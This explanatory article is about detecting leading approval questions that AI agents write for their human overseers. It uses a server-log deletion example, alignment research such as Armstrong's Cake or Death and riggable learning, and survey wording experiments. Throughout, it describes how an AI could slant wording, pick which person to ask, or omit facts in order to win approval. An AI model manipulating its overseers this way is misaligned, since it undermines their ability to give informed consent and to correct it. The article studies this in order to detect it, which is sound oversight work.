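# Testing whether an AI-written approval question is leading by varying its wording

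## What is an approval question, and what makes one leading?

An approval question is a short question in which an AI system asks its overseer, the person whose approval it must obtain, whether an action or an outcome is acceptable. For example, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) that books travel or runs servers may have to stop and ask for approval before a risky step. The agent often writes the question itself, which gives it some influence over the answer, because people's answers depend partly on wording. A question is leading if its wording pushes people towards one answer. One way to test whether an AI-written question is leading is to try other wordings on other people and see whether the answers change.

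### Why an AI would ask

Instead of having the system ask a person, designers can give it a fixed goal. They write a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and the system looks for whatever scores highest. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues explain in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) that designers usually start with a simple stand-in for what they want. The system then finds unintended behaviour that scores well, and the designers have to patch the function and try again. Feedback from a person lets the designers correct such mistakes as they turn up.

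*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) builds on an earlier proposal by Paul Christiano and defines approval as a function $\delta(s,a)$, the overseer's approval of action $a$ in situation $s$. If the overseer prefers $a_1$ to $a_2$, then $\delta(s,a_1)$ is larger than $\delta(s,a_2)$. The agent takes the action with the highest expected approval and plans no further ahead, because the overseer has already weighed the long-run consequences. This relies on the strong assumption that the overseer understands the situation well enough to weigh them.

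The Off-Switch Game, a model of cooperation between a human and an AI, also gives a theoretical reason to expect a well-built AI to defer to people of its own accord. In the model, the AI always defers because it is uncertain what the human prefers. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that an AI might not defer, because it may not value learning or may not be certain of learning the human's actual preferences. The AI's wording of a question makes this uncertainty worse if it changes the answer, because the answer is then a poor guide to what the overseer prefers.

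In practice the reasons for asking are more mundane. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a scheme in which agents carry out low-risk, reversible actions without asking, but must wait for the user to approve, reject or modify any action that is high-risk, irreversible or costly. In one part of *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents ask before acting, models received a standing policy and a task and could either act or ask. They acted where the policy required approval in only 2 of 600 cases. So getting an agent to ask does not seem to be the main difficulty, at least under an explicit policy.

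### Where the words come in

The function $\delta(s,a)$ takes the situation and the action as inputs, but not the sentence that describes the action. Yet Uesato and colleagues illustrate their idea with a scheme in which the agent sends the overseer a text description of its proposed action, the overseer scores it, and only then does the agent act. Because the overseer gives the score first, carrying out the action can't affect it, but the description can. A more accurate notation would be $\delta(s,a,q)$, where $q$ is the wording of the question and the agent chooses both $a$ and $q$.

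Uesato and colleagues' own method, decoupled approval, does not solve this problem. Its guarantee covers distortions that add the same amount to the feedback on every query, as when an agent presses a button that raises all its scores. It does not cover a leading question, which raises approval only for the action it describes. They acknowledge that many realistic distortions fall outside their assumption.

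By default, an agent has a reason to exploit the gap if its success depends on the answer. Yudkowsky says in *User manipulation* that an AI built to carry out instructions will forecast greater success where its users give it easier instructions. Armstrong and colleagues make the same point about learning. An agent that learns its goal from a person and also tries to score well on that goal has a reason to influence the person's feedback. In their example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts whichever goal that parent names. The banker's goal is worth 10 points and the doctor's is worth 1. The child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, so the child asks the mother and in effect picks the goal by picking the parent. They call a learning process riggable when the agent's choices can shift the expected result of the process in this way.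 An AI seeking approval is in the child's position when it can choose between two wordings of one question that would get different answers.

A process is unriggable if no choice the agent makes changes the expected result, but the agent's choice can still change the result in individual cases. Suppose a child can ask either parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The process is unriggable because each parent says "banker" half the time, yet in half of such families the answer depends on which parent the child asks. Similarly, two wordings of an approval question could each win approval from half the overseers, but not the same half. Comparing total approvals would show no difference between the wordings, but an AI that knew which overseers responded to which wording could still tailor the wording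 to each overseer.

An AI can write leading questions without planning to deceive anyone. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) says a system has an incentive for a behaviour when that behaviour increases the reward it receives in training. If slightly leading questions win more approvals, training that rewards approvals will favour them.

### Cake or Death

Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher formerly at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out the consequences in a deliberately silly case. An AI is unsure whether people value cake or death. *Cake, or death!*, the post in which he set out the original problem, gives such an agent a rule for choosing its action $a$:

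$$\arg\max_{a}\ \sum_{w} p(w \mid e,a)\ \sum_{u} u(w)\,p(C(u)\mid w)$$

Here $e$ is the evidence so far, $w$ is a way the world might turn out, $u$ is a candidate set of values that gives each world a score, and $C(u)$ is the claim that $u$ is the correct set. The last term causes the problem because which values count as correct depends on the world, and the agent's action helps to settle which world comes about. If a person's answer decides between cake and death, the agent can raise its score by steering the answer towards whichever is easier to supply. In *Cake or Death toy model for corrigibility*, the agent does this by choosing whom to ask. A hundred people called Harry would answer "Cake!" and one called Gertrude would answer "Death!"

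In a further version, the agent chooses how to ask, and it gets the answer "Cake" if the question is dull but "Death" if the question is sufficiently seductive. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths with the same effort. Asking the dull question leads to a score of 1 and asking the seductive one leads to a score of 3, so the agent asks the seductive question and starts killing people.

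A person who answers "Cake" to one question and "Death" to another surely has no stable preference between the two, but a learner that assumes people are rational has to find values that make both answers correct. It can do so by concluding that the person values cake in worlds where the AI asked the dull question and death in worlds where it asked the seductive one. This conclusion fits every answer the person has given, and asking either question again will only confirm it.

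Ruling that the AI's questions are special and cannot be part of what people value does not help either. Armstrong observes that once the AI has spoken, the question is a pattern of vibrations in the air, and the learner can attribute to the person a preference about vibrations. In his own solution, the AI must know that people are irrational, recognise this case as an instance, and find sound principles for deciding how to ask. He grants that many designs might learn those principles early enough. He claims only that whether many designs are safe depends on their starting assumptions.

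Deciding which of the two answers to discount is probably harder than knowing that people are suggestible, and more observation will not settle it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, split a person into a reward function $R$, which is what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into behaviour with whatever biases the person has. They prove that for any behaviour and any $R$, some planner connects the two, since a planner can produce that behaviour whatever the reward. So the answers in the story fit a person who loves cake and falls for seductive questions, but they also fit a person who loves death and is put off saying so by dull questions. Preferring the simpler explanation does not solve the problem either, as Mindermann and Armstrong show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences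 of irrational agents*.

Different answers to two wordings of a question show that the wording matters, but not which wording drew out the overseer's real view. Judging that requires an outside standard of fair questioning. In a wording test, that standard is the reference wording, a version of the same question written by an independent writer with no stake in the answer.

### Questions that try not to change the person

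Armstrong also proposed a type of question that would disturb people as little as possible. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, a hypothetical is a brief intervention that leads a person to picture a situation and judge it, such as a friend's question, an email, or something on a television in the background. It must be the first such intervention in some short period, perhaps a week, so that the reaction stays close to the person's first response. These limits exist because a long exchange would give the AI room to change the person's values when its job is to record them. A one-step hypothetical adds a little novelty by posing a problem the person has not met before, such as whether Neanderthals should have human rights if a tribe of them suddenly turned up.

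He expects the answers to contradict one another depending on phrasing and timing, and more often than answers to everyday questions do. When a reader asked whether such questions reveal hidden preferences or force people into a choice that could have gone the other way, he replied that they do a bit of both. He still thinks the contradictions are informative, because they follow patterns.

*A small example of one-step hypotheticals* (Armstrong, 2019) describes an invented case in which someone hypothetically prices a small violin many times, at different hours and in response to different phrasings. The prices scatter widely around a mean of about 5.5, but they differ between morning and evening, and also when the question accurately describes the violin as "handmade". The person may have a real and lasting preference for handmade things, or the word may just have given them a pleasant feeling.

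Nobody could collect that scatter from a real person because, Armstrong argues, one or two questions shift the person's attitude to the violin and taint the later answers. A commenter on the post, tailcalled, asked why the later answers should be the tainted ones, given that opinions usually improve with thought. That is a fair question about what people truly value, but it matters less for checking an approval question, because an overseer at work typically sees the question once, in one wording, before answering. A test should reproduce that by showing each person a single version.

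The person being asked may also have no settled view before hearing the question. *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* makes this case from a survey on press freedom, in which reversing the order of two questions raised support from 36% to 73% for letting communist journalists report from the United States. Some respondents presumably held firm views, but the post suggests that for most, the first question called up one loose attitude more strongly than another. A manager who has never thought about data retention until an AI asks about it is in much the same position.

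### Leading, loaded and framed

Whether a question is leading depends on its effect on readers, not on the writer's intentions, so an AI can write a leading question by accident.

A loaded question contains an assumption that the person seems to accept whatever they answer. "May I clear out the useless old files?" is loaded because even a person who says no appears to concede that the files are useless. Loaded questions are usually but not always leading, since an overseer who notices the assumption may refuse out of irritation.

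Framing is the choice of which side of the facts to emphasize. "Keep the last 14 months" and "destroy everything older than 14 months" can describe the same action. Even the most careful question has some framing, so framing is a fault only when it changes the answer in a way the facts do not justify.

Rewording a question can also change the facts it gives, and such changes need separate treatment because new facts *should* move people. A workable rule is that two versions differ only in wording if a reader who believed every sentence would learn the same things about the action from either one. By this rule, the violin example is less clear than it looks, because a buyer who reads "handmade" learns something that a buyer who doesn't see the word does not.

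*Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), a study of AI shopping agents, makes a similar distinction for users' instructions. Its five main versions, which range from "buy only if certain, else ask" to "just buy the best match", authorise different things, while a separate set of 24 paraphrases keeps the meaning fixed. Approval questions written by AI agents are often harder to classify. *DelegationBench* tried to sort agents' questions into requests for permission and requests for information, but in one group all 51 responses scored as permission-only named the missing fact inside the permission question.

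### The server logs

Suppose an AI runs a company's servers and wants to delete old logs, the files that record what the servers did and when. Company policy requires staff to keep logs for 12 months. Logs older than 14 months take up 30% of the company's storage, and engineers opened them twice in the past year. No other copy of them exists, so deleting them would be permanent.

| Version | Text of the question |
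|---|---|
| Neutral wording | May I delete the server logs older than 14 months? They take up 30% of our storage. Company policy requires us to keep logs for 12 months. Engineers opened logs of this age twice in the past year. No other copy exists, so nobody could restore them. |
| Leading wording, same facts | Company policy requires us to keep logs for only 12 months, yet logs older than 14 months still take up 30% of our storage. Engineers opened logs of this age just twice in the whole of the past year. No other copy exists, so nobody could restore them. Shall I go ahead and tidy them away? |
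| Added claim | The neutral wording, plus: The security team says it does not need them. |

The leading wording contains all four facts and no others. It leads the reader with the words "only", "yet", "still", "just" and "the whole of", and with a closing question that presents deletion as housekeeping already under way. If the AI had written that the logs were "clogging" the storage, the case would be less clear, because a reader might infer that space was running short, which is not one of the facts.

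Comparing the version that contains the added claim with the neutral one would measure how much the claim affects approval, whether or not it is true. If the security team did say what the question claims, an overseer has good reason to approve more readily, and a rise in approval is not evidence of a trick. If the team did not say it, the AI has lied, and the remedy is to check the claim with the team.

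Omission is harder to catch. Suppose the AI leaves out the sentence saying that no other copy exists. Every remaining sentence is true and the tone may be neutral, but the overseer no longer knows that the deletion is permanent. If the independent writers work from the AI's account of the facts, their versions will omit it too. All the wordings will get similar answers, and the question will pass the test. The list of facts therefore has to come from someone other than the AI.

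### The idea of the test

Someone who knows the servers writes down the facts. Several people with no stake in the answer each turn those facts into a question, without seeing the AI's version or one another's. A group of plausible overseers then answer one randomly assigned version each, and the tester compares the approval rates. If the AI's version gets a much higher rate than the independent versions, and the independent versions get roughly similar rates, the extra approval comes from the AI's wording. Another form of the test needs only two versions, both faithful to the facts, one written to favour yes and the other to favour no. If most people approve the deletion under both versions, their approval does not depend on the phrasing. If most approve under one and refuse under the other, a yes to the AI's own question is weak evidence that they want the logs deleted.

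## How far do human answers move when only the wording changes?

Suppose the AI's question about the server logs gets 12 percentage points more approval than an independent writer's version. Whether that is worrying depends on how much answers usually change when someone rewords a question in good faith. Survey researchers have measured this since the 1940s, mostly with split-ballot experiments, which show different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups of people. Because the groups are random, a gap in their answers that is too large to be chance must come from the difference between the versions. This gap is called the wording effect and is usually measured in percentage points.

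In the textbook examples, rewording a question moved answers by 16 to 50 points. Textbooks use these examples because the effects are large, however, and many less well-known rewordings have moved answers by 12 points or fewer.

### The textbook cases

Donald Rugg published a split ballot in 1941 that asked one group of Americans whether the country should "allow" public speeches against democracy and another group whether it should "forbid" them. Not allowing the speeches is the same policy as forbidding them, yet 62% would not allow them and only 46% would forbid them. According to Macmillan's textbook figure *It Depends How You Ask*, the researchers' explanation was that the word "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more apparent. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in the 1970s for their book *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). By then, fewer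 people wanted the speeches stopped under either wording, but a gap of similar size remained.

The General Social Survey, a long-running national survey in the United States, asks people whether the country is spending too much, too little or about the right amount on each of a list of national problems. Since the 1980s it has used a split ballot, in which one group's list includes "welfare" and another's includes "assistance to the poor". In the mid-1980s, between a fifth and a quarter of people thought the country spent too little on welfare, but more than 60% thought it spent too little on assistance to the poor. Some of that 40-point gap may not be strictly a wording effect, since "welfare" brings particular government programmes to mind and "assistance to the poor" could cover almost any kind of help. Coppock and McClellan (2019) later reused the question for replications with online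 samples.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's disease problem (1981) produced an even bigger gap. Their participants, mostly students, imagined a disease that would kill 600 people and chose between two programmes. One group could save 200 people for certain or take a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, and 72% took the certain option. The other group chose between 400 people dying for certain and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. These were the same options in different words, but only 22% took the certain one.

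Klein and colleagues repeated the disease problem with 6,271 people in the Many Labs project (2014), which reran well-known psychology experiments at dozens of sites. The effect was about half its original size, at 0.60 standard deviations compared with 1.13. For a choice between two options, 0.60 corresponds to a gap of a little under 30 percentage points. But the same project reported a larger effect than Rugg's for "forbid" and "allow".

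### More ordinary rewordings

Pew Research Center's *'Good jobs' vs. 'jobs'* describes several of its own split ballots. In January 2019, 60% of one group said that plenty of jobs were available where they lived, while 48% of the other group said that plenty of *good* jobs were. Adding "good" changes the question's meaning, so the answers should differ a little. In another experiment, Pew asked whether every state should keep two senators, after telling half the respondents that the population gap between the largest and smallest states had grown dramatically. Those respondents were slightly more likely to favour changing the system, but a majority of all respondents still wanted to keep it.

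Pew also ran an experiment that changed the facts but kept the wording the same. When people read that one person had voted illegally in an election with a million voters, 41% called it a major problem. When the number of illegal voters was 10,000, 69% did. The ten-thousandfold increase moved answers by 28 points, less than swapping "welfare" for "assistance to the poor" did.

Some rewordings barely change people's answers. Liu and Cho (2016), in *Web survey experiments on fully balanced, minimally balanced and unbalanced rating scales*, tested whether mentioning only one side of a question tilts the answers. They wrote 16 questions in four forms each. One form gave both sides, such as whether the country is heading in the right or wrong direction. Two others added a phrase such as "or not", and the last gave only one side. About 1,000 people saw each form in their first survey and about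 500 in their second.

Only one of the 16 questions, about following the news, showed a significant difference. When it gave both sides, 83% of people said they followed the news regularly, compared with 87% or 88% with the other forms. Sixteen tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about one such result by chance. The gap between the highest and lowest of the four groups ranged from 2 to 7 points, depending on the question. One question asked the respondent's gender, and the share of men ranged from 33% to 39%. The wording can hardly have changed that, so a 6-point gap among four groups of 500 can easily be chance.

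Earlier studies were less reassuring. Liu and Cho cite a 1979 study by Hedges, who compared balanced and unbalanced questions in face-to-face interviews and found significant differences in five of seven comparisons. Liu and Cho expected a web survey to differ because people see both answers on the screen even when the question is one-sided, whereas a listener may take in only the side that the interviewer reads out. An overseer who clicks "approve" or "reject" is much like the web respondents, while one who answers a voice assistant is closer to the people Hedges interviewed. Liu and Cho also report that in Schuman and Presser's telephone surveys, formal balance made no significant difference, but adding an argument for the other side sometimes did. Which reasons an AI includes in its question therefore probably matters more than whether the sentence ends with "or not".

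Writers can't always tell which rewordings are harmless. *SurveyMan* (2014), a paper about software that finds faults in surveys, includes a test in which people answered 16 questions about whether numbers are odd or even. Each person saw one randomly chosen version of each question, and the versions differed slightly in the question and the answer options. For several questions, people gave substantially different answers to versions that the writer may have thought equivalent.

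The effect of a wording can also vary by country. Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of replication or generalization*, repeated an American experiment in which the word "freedom" raised support for allowing a speech against religion. The word had this effect in the United States and some other countries but not everywhere, and the researchers attribute the difference to cultural values. A tester who tries out wordings on people from one country may therefore miss an effect on overseers in another.

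### Answer options and true figures

An AI that asks for approval also chooses which answers to offer and which facts to put first. In *Our research shows how word choice can have a huge impact*, Greenberg and Harris (2022) tried to get contradictory results from one poll by varying both. They asked 1,350 Americans, mostly conservatives, whether the country spends too little on its military. When the only answers were "too little" and "too much", 61% said too little. When people could also answer "about right", 30% chose it.

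Most of the doubling came from people who would have preferred not to take a side, since 43% chose the middle option when they had it. Without that option, the share saying "too little" was 31 points higher and the share saying "too much" was 12 points higher. Among people who took a side, "too little" rose only from 52% to 61%. An AI that offers only yes and no would get a similar boost in yes answers if undecided people lean towards yes.

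Greenberg and Harris also showed most participants one of seven true statements about military spending before the question. Among those who saw the spending as a share of the whole federal budget, 62% said it was too low. Only 26.5% said so among those who saw it as a share of discretionary spending, a much smaller total that leaves out mandatory social programmes. These were the highest and lowest results of any group, so the 35.5-point gap overstates the effect of a typical change of figure. The statements also give different facts, so the gap is not purely an effect of wording. But an AI writing an approval question can choose between true figures in the same way.

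### People who rate AI behaviour

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called annotators compare or score an AI's outputs, and the AI learns to produce what they rate highly. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested whether the question annotators are asked changes their choices. Participants first learned a simple game in which a van drives round a grid, collects coins and pays for each move. They then looked at pairs of paths and picked one from each. Nine people answered "Which path do you prefer?", nine answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and nine answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

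The researchers wrote the second question, about "immediate outcomes", to draw people towards the path that scored more points along the way. People chose that path 54.8% of the time under the plain question and 65.2% under the second. The third question, meant to favour the path that came closer to the best possible play, made no detectable difference. People chose that path 69.9% of the time under the plain question and 68.7% under the third.

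The 10-point rise is statistically significant ($p = 0.016$), but the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests because the test treats every choice as independent, although the same nine people made about 50 choices each. The researchers had also voted among themselves for the questions most likely to steer people, and the winning questions plainly ask about different things, so an ordinary paraphrase would probably shift answers less. Training people to follow the points rule in a related experiment had a larger effect, raising agreement from 53.7% to 75.5%.

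In a follow-up with ten people per wording, the van could enter tunnels that sent it to random places. Neither reworded question moved people significantly towards the rule it was meant to favour. One of them, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", moved people significantly towards the other rule, so a question can evidently steer people in a direction its writer didn't intend.

### Answers without opinions

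Answers can also move because the people giving them hold no settled view on the matter. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, argue that RLHF often wrongly treats such answers, known as non-attitudes, as preferences. The idea of a non-attitude goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions were only weakly related to their own earlier answers. When Schuman and Presser asked about a farm trade bill that almost nobody could have heard of, about 30% of people offered an opinion. When the question made it easy to admit to having no opinion, only about 10% offered one.

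Ghafouri and colleagues found similar behaviour among annotators. One annotator scored the same exchange, in which a user says "Hello" and the AI greets them back, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. It is hard to see what preference those scores could express. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish such non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. Unlike a non-attitude, a constructed preference reveals something about what the person cares about. For example, another annotator gave 87 and then 54 to an AI's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because the answer seemed balanced on one day and evasive on another.

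They looked at 44 cases in which an annotator gave the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart, and classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. To classify the cases, they judged for themselves whether anybody could plausibly hold a view on the exchange. They examined only inconsistent scores, so the shares do not show how common non-attitudes are overall.

Ghafouri and colleagues ran a small survey in which 15 people rated the harmfulness of two pairs of prompts on a scale from 1 to 100. The prompts in each pair made the same request in different words. The average rating shifted by 17.7 points across the two pairs, but only one of the two shifts was statistically significant ($p = 0.025$). They also report that about 13% of participants, which would be two people, moved by 15 points or more on either pair. That is hard to reconcile with an average shift of 17.7,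 since nearly everyone else would have had to move in the same direction by almost 15 points. The survey is therefore weak evidence of how much wording changes people's answers.

Ghafouri and colleagues' larger, more informative analysis uses PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harm of prompts from 0 to 100. It covers three pairs of prompts that they judged equivalent. Between 90 and 100 people rated both prompts in each pair. In a pair about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, the average rating fell from 79.6 to 64.7 when the technical terms changed. In a pair about finding weaknesses in software, which also appears in the small survey, the averages were 48.2 and 49.3. In a pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, both averages were 6.2.

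For the software pair, the average moved by about 1 point, but 22.2% of annotators moved by more than 30 points. Some went up and others went down, so the changes mostly cancelled out. A split ballot that compares only the totals would miss them. Wording may not explain all of these changes, since the annotator who scored "Hello" three ways was shown the same wording each time. To separate the effect of wording from this inconsistency, a tester would need to give some people the same question twice and see how often their answers change.

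Ghafouri and colleagues' most quoted result, that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, comes from changing who votes, not from changing the wording. They counted annotators as inconsistent if their scores varied a lot among prompts on one theme, such as privacy or self-harm, compared with random selections of their own scores. They then drew groups of five annotators, once from everyone and once from the more consistent half, and compared the majority verdicts. According to an appendix, the verdict flipped on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted and on 11 when only the less consistent half did.

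But prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. A careful annotator who gives 20 to a mild question about self-harm and 95 to a dangerous one would look inconsistent by this measure, while someone who gives 90 to everything on the theme would look reliable. The less consistent half also rated harm 13.2 points lower on average, so leaving them out would change some close verdicts to "harmful" whether or not their answers were noise. The result still shows that verdicts from five people depend heavily on which five are chosen.

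### Questions from a chatbot

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, studied misleading questions from an AI. They showed 200 people a silent two-and-a-half-minute video of an armed robbery and randomly divided them into four groups. Three groups then answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained false information. One mentioned the place "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot. The first group used an ordinary form, the second a scripted chatbot, and the third a chatbot built on a language model. The fourth group answered no questions at this stage. Everyone then took a memory test about the video.

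People who had seen no misleading questions gave false answers on an average of 10.8% of the five points at issue. The average was 21.6% after the form, 26.8% after the scripted chatbot and 36.4% after the language-model chatbot. (Chan and colleagues sometimes misdescribe these averages as percentages of people misled.) The form and the scripted chatbot did not differ significantly, so there is little sign that a question misleads people more just because a chatbot asks it.

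Only the language-model chatbot agreed with people's answers and reinforced them, as the researchers had instructed it to. When someone accepted the false detail about the car, it praised their attention and added that the camera had probably recorded the vehicle. The extra false memories therefore came from a conversation that confirmed the mistake. All three sets of questions also planted false information, so the experiment is better evidence about lying to witnesses than about slanted wording when the facts are right. A week later, the language-model group still gave false answers 36.8% of the time, while the group with no misleading questions had risen to 20.4%, narrowing the gap from about 26 percentage points to 16.

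A question alone can lead people to believe a claim. *Do survey questions spread conspiracy beliefs* (2023) describes a panel survey in which people who had answered a standard question about a conspiracy theory were significantly more likely to endorse it later. An overseer who answers an AI's question may likewise carry the question's assumptions into the next decision.

### The effects side by side

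| Experiment | What changed | People | Result | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | Lives saved or lives lost | About 150 per version | 72% or 22% took the certain option | 50 points |
| General Social Survey | "Assistance to the poor" or "welfare" | US national samples | Over 60%, or 20–25%, said "too little" | About 40 points |
| Greenberg and Harris | Which true figure came first | Two groups out of 1,350 people | 62% or 26.5% said "too little" | 35.5 points |
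| Greenberg and Harris | No middle option, or one | 1,350 in total | 61% or 30% said "too little" | 31 points |
| Many Labs | Lives saved or lives lost | 6,271 in total | Effect of 0.60 standard deviations | Just under 30 points |
| Rugg | "Not allow" or "forbid" | US national samples | 62% or 46% were against the speeches | 16 points |
| Pew Research Center | "Jobs" or "good jobs" | US adults | 60% or 48% said plenty were available | 12 points |
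| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | "Immediate outcomes" or plain question | 9 per version | 65.2% or 54.8% of choices fitted the points rule | 10 points |
| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | "Decision-making" or plain question | 9 per version | 68.7% or 69.9% of choices fitted the best-play rule | About −1 point |
| Liu and Cho | One side or both sides in the question | About 500 or 1,000 per version | 1 significant difference in 16 questions | 2–7 points |
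| Ghafouri and colleagues, PluriHarms | Different words for a similar request | 90–100 per pair | Average harm ratings for three pairs | 0, 1 and 15 points on a 100-point scale |
| Ghafouri and colleagues, survey | Different words for the same request | 15 | Average harm ratings for two pairs | 17.7 points on a 100-point scale |
| Chan and colleagues | False details on a form, or no questions | 200 in four groups | 21.6% or 10.8% false answers | 11 points, from false information |
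| Chan and colleagues | False details from an agreeing chatbot, or no questions | 200 in four groups | 36.4% or 10.8% false answers | 26 points, from false information |

### When to expect a large effect

A common assumption is that wording matters most to people with weak opinions. YouGov relied on it when choosing Britain's membership of the European Convention on Human Rights as the topic for a split ballot on leading questions, because the issue is complicated and the average person has no strong view on it. Hippler and Schwarz (1986) traced the gap between "forbid" and "allow" questions to indifferent people. Someone who doesn't much care about something will decline both to forbid it and to allow it, since both sound like taking a stand.

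Krosnick and Schuman (1988) examined many survey experiments and found that people whose attitudes were intense, important to them or certain were mostly no less affected by changes to the question than other people. The clear exception was the middle option, which mainly attracted people with weak views. So a tester cannot assume that a confident overseer is unaffected by wording.

The answer options are a more dependable warning sign. People who can't say that they don't know or have no preference must still answer yes or no, and they may base their answer on the wording. Many people will avoid choosing a side if the options allow it. When Pew asked whether Donald Trump or the Democratic leaders in Congress should take the lead in solving the country's problems, 54% chose "both" in the version that offered it. If an approval question has only two buttons, these people's answers look the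 same as those of people who have made up their minds.

Wording probably affects answers more when the subject is unfamiliar, but there is little evidence for this. In the PluriHarms data, 24.2% of annotators changed their ratings by more than 30 points on the reactor pair and 22.2% on the software pair, against 5% on the pair about Goldman Sachs. The reactor and software prompts are full of technical terms. However, the Goldman Sachs prompts scored only about 6 out of 100 for harm, so their ratings had little room to fall.

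The same thing happens at the top of a scale. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), people who work on recommendation systems report that it is hard to get users to give anything but a 4 or a 5 on five-point scales, because a question such as whether a post was "worth your time" sets a low bar. If 95% of overseers approve an action under neutral wording, even a heavily slanted question can raise approval by only 5 percentage points.

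Education makes people modestly less sensitive to wording at best. Liu and Cho cite an analysis of Schuman and Presser's experiments, which found that added counterarguments swayed less educated people slightly more, but they found no consistent difference by education in their own surveys.

Wording also sways experts. McNeil and colleagues (1982) gave physicians, patients and business students figures on two treatments for lung cancer, surgery and radiation. Surgery offered better long-term survival but carried some risk of immediate death. When the figures showed how many people survived, 18% of respondents chose radiation, compared with 44% when the same figures showed how many died. The physicians were as susceptible to the change in wording as the patients.

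Having already thought about the particular issue may help more. Liu and Cho report that in Hedges's study, older people were less affected by the form of questions about health, and they suggest that older people had already formed opinions on the subject. An engineer who decided last year how long the company should keep its logs is probably harder to lead than one who knows as much about servers but has never considered the question.

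## How does a test with several independently written wordings work?

Even a rewording written in good faith can change people's answers, so if the AI's wording gets more approval than one other version, either could be the unusual one. The test therefore compares the AI's wording with several reference wordings, whose writers work from the tester's notes and never see the AI's version. Before any overseer answers, other people check that all the versions mean the same thing.

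No published study seems to have run this whole procedure with human overseers answering approval questions written by an AI. The closest precedent comes from psychology. In *Crowdsourcing hypothesis tests*, Landy, Jia and colleagues had up to 13 teams of researchers each design a study for each of five research questions, on topics such as moral judgement and negotiation. No team saw another team's design, the original study's methods or the direction of its result. More than 15,000 people then took part, each in randomly chosen versions. For four of the five questions, different versions produced statistically significant effects in opposite directions. The teams designed whole experiments, so rewording a single question would presumably cause less disagreement.

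### Writing the specification

With the facts supplied by someone other than the AI, the tester's notes for the server logs could look like this:

| Item | Notes |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | Delete all server logs older than 14 months |
| Policy | Staff must keep logs for 12 months |
| Storage | These logs take up 30% |
| Use | Engineers opened them twice in the past year |
| Other copies | None, so deletion is permanent |
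| Answers | "Approve", "Do not approve", "I need more information" |

Short notes are better than full sentences, since writers tend to reuse whatever phrasing they receive.

The answer options belong in the notes because a question's meaning can depend on them. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, give an example from a project that needed 25 versions of each survey question to train language models. Some survey questions are fragments that make sense only with their answers. When GPT-5.6-Sol, a language model, received one fragment without its answers, it misread the question and wrote five versions that did not fit them. When it also received the answers, all five versions fitted. An approval question such as "How should I proceed?" is also unclear on its own, because only the buttons underneath show what the overseer is deciding.

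The notes should leave out the reason for the test, because a writer who knows that the AI may be pushing for approval might overcompensate and fill the question with warnings. Landy and colleagues gave their teams each research question in a form that favoured neither result, so that nobody would design materials to confirm a prediction.

Suppose four writers turn the notes into questions. Each writer draws one of the four facts by lot and puts it before the others, so that the order varies. With the AI's leading wording, that makes five versions:

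| Version | Text of the question |
|---|---|
| AI | Company policy requires us to keep logs for only 12 months, yet logs older than 14 months still take up 30% of our storage. Engineers opened logs of this age just twice in the whole of the past year. No other copy exists, so nobody could restore them. Shall I go ahead and tidy them away? |
| Writer 1 | Do you approve deleting all server logs older than 14 months? This would be permanent, as there is no other copy. The logs use 30% of the company's storage. Engineers opened them twice in the past year. Company policy is to keep logs for 12 months. |
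| Writer 2 | Server logs more than 14 months old fill 30% of the company's storage. Staff have to keep logs for 12 months under company policy. Engineers opened the older logs twice in the past year. There is no other copy, so nobody could get them back. Should the AI delete them? |
| Writer 3 | The AI is asking to delete every server log older than 14 months. Engineers opened these logs twice in the past year, and nobody could recover them because no other copy exists. Deleting them would free 30% of the company's storage. Company policy requires staff to keep logs for 12 months. Do you approve? |
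| Writer 4 | Company policy requires staff to keep server logs for 12 months. May the AI permanently erase those older than 14 months? No other copy exists. They occupy 30% of storage, and engineers opened them on two occasions in the past year. |

None of the writers is perfectly neutral. Writer 3 presents the storage as something to gain, while writer 1 opens with the loss. The test needs small slants like these to measure how much good-faith wordings differ.

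### Why the writers must be independent

The comparison works only if the slants of the reference wordings have nothing to do with the slant of the AI's wording. Let $\mu$ be the approval rate that a perfectly even-handed question would get, and let $b_i$ be the number of percentage points that wording $i$ adds to that rate or takes away from it. The gap between the AI's wording and the average reference wording is then

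$$(\mu+b_{\text{AI}})-(\mu+\bar b_{\text{ref}})=b_{\text{AI}}-\bar b_{\text{ref}}$$

Nobody can observe $\mu$, but the tester doesn't need to know it because it cancels out. Unfortunately, any slant that the references share with the AI's wording also cancels out.

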